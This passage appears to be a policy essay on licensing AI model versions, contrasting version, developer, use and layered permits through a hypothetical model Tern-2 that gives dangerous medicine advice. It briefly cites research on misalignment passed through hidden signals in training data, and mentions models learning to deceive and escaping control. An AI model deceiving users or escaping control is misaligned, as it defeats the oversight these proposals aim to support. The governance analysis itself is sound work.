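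A method that repairs one model may also fail on the next. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same alignment training and found that they could adopt different values, depending on documents they had learned from earlier. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internal workings to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. A regulator could approve Tern's method in advance, as the FDA does in a change control plan, but it would still have to see test results for each new version.

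### Notify, test or reapply

A workable rule would sort changes into three classes according to what they could affect.

| Class | Changes to Tern-2 | What Tern must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | A redesigned chat page, a reworded system prompt, a stricter filter | Tell the regulator what changed, no later than the release |
| Test | Any retraining, a compressed copy, a looser filter | Pass tests agreed in the permit, file the results and release the new version in stages |
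| Reapply | A new purpose such as prescribing, a major new ability such as operating a computer unaided, or a result outside the agreed limits | Wait for the regulator's decision |

Notification is enough for changes that don't alter the weights or weaken any safeguard. Notification should be quick, because a developer may need to reword a prompt or add a filter on a Sunday night, as OpenAI did. Each notice would update a register of what was running and when, much like the identification number on a car's software. The regulator could still order a test if a reworded prompt seemed likely to cause problems.

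Every retrained version belongs at least in the middle class, however little it was retrained. Tern and the regulator would agree on the tests when Tern first applied. Like the tests for reinstatement, they should cover unrelated subjects and use questions Tern has not seen. They should also include questions worded to resemble the new training data. If the new version passed, Tern could release it without waiting for a decision.

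The test must include enough questions to show whether a new version meets the agreed limits. Suppose Tern-2 gives a dangerous answer to 1 percent of difficult medical questions, and the permit requires Tern to show with 95 percent confidence that a new version's rate is below 1.5 percent. With 1,000 questions, a version just as safe as Tern-2 would fail more than half the time. With 10,000, it would almost always pass, and a version whose true rate was 1.5 percent would pass less than 5 percent of the time. Software can run 10,000 questions in an afternoon, so most of the work would be checking the answers.

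Tern should always compare a new version with the last one that the regulator fully assessed. If it only had to compare each version with the one before, and each could be half a percentage point worse, ten updates could raise the rate of dangerous answers from 1 percent to 6 percent without failing a test.

Tern would have to reapply for anything the original tests did not cover. For example, a model that can operate a computer could cause harm that no set of medical questions would reveal. Tern would also have to apply separately for any model it trained from scratch instead of retraining Tern-2. If Tern retrained Tern-2 using a third of the original computing power, the regulator could reasonably demand a full assessment, but a small amount of training should never excuse Tern from the tests.

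Repairs should have a faster route when the version on sale is dangerous. Tern could first block questions about medicines, which only requires a notice. It could then release the retrained version once that version passed the tests for the known fault and a shorter general test, and complete the remaining tests within two weeks. The new version might have other faults, but customers would otherwise keep using a version that the regulator already knew to be harmful. This route would not be open while the permit was suspended, because the old version would no longer put customers at risk and the regulator could wait for the full results.

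Developers would have a reason to describe large changes as small ones, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Chinese providers already decide for themselves which model updates are "important" enough for a new safety assessment. Under the three-class rule, Tern would have less room to understate a change, because any change in the weights changes the hash in the permit and requires a test. It could more easily dispute whether a new ability is "major". The permit should therefore list the abilities that count as major, and the regulator should retest a few updates at random each year.

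### What a successor inherits

If Tern retrains Tern-2 while Tern-2's permit is suspended, the suspension should also apply to the retrained version, Tern-2.1. But Tern should not have to start a new application just because it repaired the weights. If the change would normally require only a test, Tern-2.1 should take over the suspended permit and return to the market once it meets the conditions for reinstatement.

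Tern-3 is harder to classify. If Tern trained it from scratch on other data, suspending Tern-2 should not block sales of Tern-3, but Tern should still have to test it for the ibuprofen error. If Tern trained it on Tern-2's answers, Tern should not sell it until it passes that test.

Removing the bad answers from the training data may not be enough. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a version of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it produce sequences of numbers. They deleted every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but a model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. The effect seems to depend on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights, which is common when a company builds one product from another. So Tern could not clear Tern-3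 just by showing that its training data contained no wrong answers about ibuprofen.

A record of violations should be treated differently from a suspension. Hidden incidents and late reports count against Tern itself, so they should stay on its record however it retrains Tern-2. Dangerous answers are evidence about a particular set of weights, and they should stay on the model's record through retraining until tests and experience show that the fault is gone.

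Experience with the repaired version can supply the second part of that proof. Suppose Tern-2 led to one customer being hospitalized for every 10 million sessions, and the repaired version has handled 30 million without a similar case. If the repair had changed nothing, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no such cases. The regulator could then stop counting the old cases against the model. Sessions are a better measure than months, because a version that hardly anyone uses could go months without a case even if the repair had failed.

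Good results should not pass to a successor as easily as bad ones. Even if Tern-2 passed a test on children's medicines last year, Tern-2.1 might not pass it today, since the retraining may have changed those answers too. This may seem unfair to Tern, but Tern can repeat an old test cheaply, while a customer has no way to know that an old result no longer applies.

Inheriting violations could also discourage repairs. If Tern-2.1 permanently carried every old violation and Tern-3 carried none, Tern might abandon a model it could have fixed and release one that nobody had used. Letting old violations lapse after a proven repair reduces that temptation, as does requiring Tern-3 to pass the same test.

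Customers who fine-tune a model should inherit only the part of the record that concerns the weights. The bank that fine-tuned Tern-2 on its own letters should not have to answer for Tern's late report. If another company bought Tern-2 and continued to sell it, the buyer should take over the suspension and any unfinished repairs. Otherwise, Tern could escape both by selling the model to a firm with a clean record.

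## Should permits attach to model versions, or to developers and uses?

A version permit works well against a fault in a model's weights, but poorly against a dishonest developer or a careless customer. A layered scheme could address all three by registering developers, issuing permits for versions and setting extra conditions for dangerous uses, but it would create more paperwork and more disputes about who is responsible.

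### The case for version permits

An error in Tern-2's weights affects every customer, and a single order against the model would cover them all. With use permits alone, the regulator would have to act against the pharmacy chain, then its rival, then each hospital that reported the same problem.

That order would leave Tern-1 and Tern-3 on sale, so customers could switch to them. Officials would also find it easier to issue, because few would close a whole company over bad advice about ibuprofen.

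A smaller penalty may deter developers more if officials are more willing to use it. Suppose Tern earns $20 million a month from Tern-2 and $100 million a month from all its models. A two-month suspension would cost it $40 million if it covered only Tern-2, and $200 million if it covered the whole company. If officials would suspend the version in half the cases that deserved it, but the company in only one in twenty, Tern's expected loss in each such case would be $20 million under the version-level power and $10 million under the company-wide one. Nobody has measured how AI developers respond to such threats, so either power could deter more in practice.

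The threat of suspension also weakens as a version nears retirement. If Tern plans to retire Tern-2 in two weeks, a suspension would cost it about $10 million at most. Extending the suspension to retrained versions would restore some of the deterrent, and a record that stays with the company would restore more.

### Proposals since 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* described a deployment licence that would last only as long as the developer complied with safety standards. The paper argued that licensing was too heavy a burden for the models of 2023. It recommended that governments invest in standards and tests first, because rushed rules could lock in the wrong requirements.

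Since then, the leading developers have drawn different conclusions. OpenAI, whose head asked Congress in 2023 to introduce licences, published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June 2026. Under it, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

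Anthropic moved the other way eight days later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares advanced models to aeroplanes and argues that the government should block or reverse a release that fails safety tests. Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws, because nobody knew exactly which dangers to regulate. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests that an agency could bar a developer from releasing more models until it corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Two days later the Commerce Department ordered the restrictions on Fable and Mythos.

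*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes a certificate that would attach to a deployment instead of a model. It would cover a model together with its data, the actions it can take, its human supervision, its shutdown controls and its intended use, in one jurisdiction. Assessors would give the deployment five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, control and auditability. In high-risk settings every score would have to reach a threshold, so high accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. If the threshold were 70 for tutoring and 90 for medicine, scoring 80 on everything would be enough for a tutoring deployment but not for a medical one.

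The formula needs work because the paper defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet a deployment passes only if its score is high enough. Presumably a high score is meant to indicate low risk.

The revocation mechanism is more useful. Each certificate would have an expiry date and a digital fingerprint of the evidence behind it. The regulator would record any suspension or revocation in a public log that reveals tampering. A hospital's software could check the log before using the model, and an insurer could refuse to cover a system without a valid certificate. With a similar log for version permits, a business that bought Tern-2 through a reseller could check for a suspension itself instead of relying on the reseller to report it.

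A deployment certificate is less suited to dealing with a fault in the weights, because the regulator would have to withdraw the certificate of every business using Tern-2. The paper argues that safety failures come from causes such as missing logs and bad incentives, which are not properties of models. But the experiments with insecure code show that training can also cause failures, by making a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

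Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would not create a permit, but it comes closer to suspending a version by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a named model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.

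Each order would have to include the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Unless it included an exception, an order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and any model later trained largely on its outputs. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

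### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large companies, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They think models change too quickly for a law to define which ones are dangerous. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Shortly before the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding.

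The same weights can also become more capable after release. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have more time to work on a question, and a developer can run hundreds of small models together on a difficult job. Regulators who based a permit on how Tern-2 performed with ten seconds per question might therefore know little about how it would perform with an hour. The permit could limit running time and tools, but it would then cover part of the deployed system as well as the weights.

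Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a research secret from a foreign government, or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test, because the danger would appear only when someone used them together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that regulators would have to keep deciding what counts as a new model. They would instead require companies to report major new capabilities at regular intervals, and to disclose any decision likely to add substantial risk, whether the company called it a new model or an update. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

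The comparison with drugs partly supports version permits, though. Tern-2's weights stay the same after release, as a pill does, although the service around them can change daily, like a bank's. A regulator can demand reports without defining a model, but it must identify a model to order a company to stop offering it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law aimed at companies may include rules about models.

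Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider two objections. A company might split its research spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. The harder problem is that smaller companies may one day build very dangerous models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that. Their proposal concerns only the most advanced AI, so it was not meant for ordinary errors such as bad advice about ibuprofen.

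The campaign group ControlAI would go further and license developers of advanced AI through a three-tier system meant to keep their models safe before, during and after development. A regulator with that power could act against a company that lied, but closing the company would also take its safe models out of use.

### Regulating uses

There is a good case for regulating what people do with a model, because an answer that is harmless in a novel can be deadly in a pharmacy. Agencies that oversee medicine or banking already know the dangers in their fields. Developers could release models without waiting for a licence, and a furniture shop using one would not have to meet standards written for hospitals.

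Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules on uses of AI can become broader than anyone intended. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required companies to write impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to services such as jobs, loans or health care. Read literally, it might have required an assessment from a company that posted a job on social media, because an algorithm selects who sees the ad. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that this paperwork would discourage businesses from trying new uses of AI.

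A short list of regulated uses would avoid much of that problem. A law could require permission to advise patients on medicines, for example, without covering every decision that affects someone's health care. But a pharmacy still can't tell whether Tern-2 learned to deceive people during training. Someone with better access to the model has to test it, and the results need to reach every business that depends on them.

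### Liability and insurance

Under liability law, officials would not have to decide in advance which models are safe. If Tern had to compensate the patients who took its advice, it would have a reason to prevent the error, and it knows more about Tern-2 than any regulator does. An insurer could charge Tern more, or refuse to cover it, if its testing was poor. Liability can also cover harms that nobody thought to mention in a permit.

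But compensation can't help someone who has died, and a company can't pay more than it has. If Tern is worth $1 billion and one of its models could cause $10 billion in damage, Tern has a financial reason to worry about only a tenth of the harm. Smith notes in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that how severe the harm could be is one reason people prefer licences to a system that acts only after harm occurs.

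Insurance helps if the insurer can judge the risk. *AI Deployment Authorisation* argues that insurers lack a standard measure for setting prices, and that its proposed certificate would supply one. The paper would also let insurers terminate an authorization. That seems unwise, because an insurer pays for accidents but receives only the premium, so it might withdraw a service whose benefits to patients outweigh the risk. The insurer should be free to cancel its own cover, but a regulator should decide whether to suspend the authorization.

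Liability works better alongside permits than instead of them. Khan considers liability the part of OpenAI's blueprint that could give the other duties consequences, but notes that the blueprint states it only as a general principle. Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law. Otherwise, a developer might do the minimum to get its permit and ignore a danger the permit did not cover.

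The FRONTIER Act would protect the private organizations that assess the largest developers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. An assessor could still lose its licence, and people could still sue over death or serious injury if they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The protection might attract more assessors, but it would leave it to the government to punish ordinary carelessness.

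### Speed, lost service and cost

AI companies can release several model versions in the time an agency takes to write one rule. Mark and Scher fear that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and Smith suggests that speed may be the most important quality in a regulator. Under OpenAI's blueprint, models could reach the public before anyone had finished testing them if CAISI were short of staff.

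If the law already defines the grounds for suspension, an agency can suspend a version's permit as soon as it can reproduce a serious fault, without writing a new rule each time. It can also issue permits on registration alone, so that routine releases do not wait in a queue. For versions that are retired before they produce enough incidents to judge, the regulator would still need tests and a record of the developer's conduct.

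A suspension can also cut off people who depend on the model, as happened in June 2026. The regulator can limit the disruption by blocking only the dangerous use, or by giving customers a few days to switch when the danger allows it. Hospitals and other critical services should keep a tested alternative. These measures would not fully protect a business that had built its whole product around Tern-2, but suspending all of the developer's models would leave it with even fewer options.

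Permits can also protect large companies from competition. If testing each version costs $2 million, one release takes 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $2 billion, but 20 percent for a start-up that brings in $10 million. Khan compares the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's blueprint to a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the most advanced part of the industry. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of trying to lock in its dominance.

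Subsidies would help, as would registering low-risk models without expensive tests. Exempting every small company would not, because a small company can sell a dangerous model. The cost of certification is also a reason to keep it in public hands. *AI Deployment Authorisation* describes "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" as strategic advantages of its scheme, but they would be costs to anyone who had to buy a certificate.

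Public testing would reduce the burden, but someone would still have to prepare records and answer questions for every new version, and that work would take up a larger share of a small firm's budget.

### Politics and expertise

Officials could use suspensions to punish companies they dislike. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI regulator modelled on the FDA to do this, and considers the risk especially high for products that people use to express themselves. The left-leaning Center for American Progress similarly fears that an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model but refuse it to the Democratic National Committee, or block a model while a competitor backed by the president's family stays on sale.

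This danger exists even without permits, since the Commerce Department stopped Fable and Mythos without a permit law. Afterwards, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Published grounds for permit decisions would at least give developers rules to follow and courts rules to enforce. But a permit law would also give officials routine power over many more models, so its safeguards would matter a great deal.

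Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act only on listed violations, would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and might need a court order for any penalty. In an emergency, it could act before a court ruled, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

The FRONTIER Act gives the commerce secretary more freedom. The secretary could issue a provisional order before any technical assessment. The secretary would have to consult the official in charge of AI security but would not need that official's agreement. The secretary would also have to notify Congress of each order within three days and publish final orders, with sensitive details removed. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to consider a power to override restrictions.

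Political bias can affect which models a regulator tests, before it issues any order. A court can check whether Tern-2 gave dangerous answers, but it would struggle to establish why the regulator tested Tern-2 and not a rival's model. The regulator should therefore give comparable models the same basic tests, and choose which to examine further at random or after credible reports.

Regulators may also lack the knowledge to judge what they find. Smith observes that most machine learning experts work in industry and universities. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that this could leave an agency dependent on the companies it oversees. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs.

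How much this matters depends on the fault. A pharmacist can recognize a dangerous answer about ibuprofen without knowing how the model produced it. Confirming a known fault is also easier than proving in advance that a model has none. But Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, so an agency would have much less evidence for judging that risk.

Outside evaluators could help if developers did not choose the most lenient ones. Anthropic's framework suggests rating evaluators and, in important cases, randomly assigning one of the best. Khan thinks a government tester might be faster and more independent, since only about five companies build the most advanced models.

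### Free speech

A law that requires permission before someone can speak is a prior restraint, and US courts rarely accept one without strong safeguards. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether software or the output of language models counts as speech.

Mark and Scher expect First Amendment protection to differ for each part of an AI system. Training algorithms probably have some protection, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with one another. Weights probably do not, because they tell a machine what to do and people don't use them to exchange ideas. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s encryption case that is not binding today, courts treated readable source code as expression, but an appeals court did not extend that to the code a machine runs.

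A chatbot's answers are probably protected speech, because people use them to express themselves and have a right to receive information. Suspending Tern-2 could therefore restrict speech even if its weights are not protected. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme could still survive a court challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government had to justify each refusal.

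A court would also ask whether a restriction targets the content of the model's output. If it does, the government must normally show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Otherwise, the restriction only has to be substantially related to an important interest.

If the regulator blocked only Tern-2's medical answers, it would stop less speech than by suspending the whole version, but it would single out a subject. A full suspension would look more neutral but also cut off people who use Tern-2 to write novels. When the danger is confined to medicine, the narrower order is probably still easier to defend, because a restriction substantially broader than necessary would fail even the easier test.

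The government would also have a strong reason to prevent poisoning. Courts have sometimes accepted less immediate dangers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in subjects such as law, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think this decision could help the government defend limits on AI that might assist with biological weapons. The decision would be much less helpful in defending a regulator that suspended a model for its political opinions, so a permit law should explicitly prohibit suspensions on that ground.

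### One model, three kinds of permit

Suppose a school also uses Tern-2 to tutor children, and independent testers have found its lessons safe. When used in medicine, the model still gives the dangerous answer about ibuprofen. Tern found the error in its own tests before release but left the results out of its permit application.

| Scheme | Dangerous medical answers | Safe tutoring | Hidden test results |
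|---|---|---|---|
| Version permit | A suspension covers every copy | Stops as well, unless the regulator can restrict one use | The regulator can suspend Tern-2, but Tern-3 may start with a clean record |
| Developer permit | Stop if the regulator suspends Tern | Stops, along with all Tern's other services | The regulator can inspect the company, restrict it or close it |
| Use permit | Each medical business must stop using Tern-2 | Continues | Tern holds no permit that the regulator could suspend |
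| Layered permit | The regulator bars medical use of every copy | Continues | The regulator can act against Tern's registration |

Under the layered scheme, Tern would have to register as a developer, report incidents and keep its test results. Tern-2 would have its own permit, with a record of its weights and approved uses. A business that wanted to use Tern-2 for medical advice would need separate permission, because the business would control the model's instructions and supervision.

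The regulator would first bar medical use of Tern-2 and its close descendants. It would then demand the missing results and prevent Tern from releasing new models until an independent evaluator had checked its other applications. The school could keep its tutor because the evidence of safety did not come from Tern. If Tern had supplied that evidence, the regulator would need to repeat the tests, since a company that hid one set of results may have hidden others. Clear evidence that Tern-2 was also dangerous as a tutor would justify suspending the whole version.

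Not every layer should apply to everyone. The furniture shop should not need permission to answer questions about delivery, and a developer with a few low-risk models might only need to register. A shared public log could show which restrictions apply, so a business would not have to ask several agencies before using a model.

The FRONTIER Act already combines some of these layers. It places heavier duties on larger developers and lets the commerce secretary restrict a named model for particular uses or users. But its emergency power covers only imminent risks of catastrophe, with the same threshold for casualties and property damage as California's SB 53. The danger must also involve weapons, a cyberattack, serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. The error about ibuprofen would not qualify, so health regulators would still need their own power to stop it.

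Congress would also have to decide which department is in charge. The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the commerce secretary (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). If both bills passed unchanged, one department could restrict a model's cybersecurity functions while the other ordered a complete shutdown.
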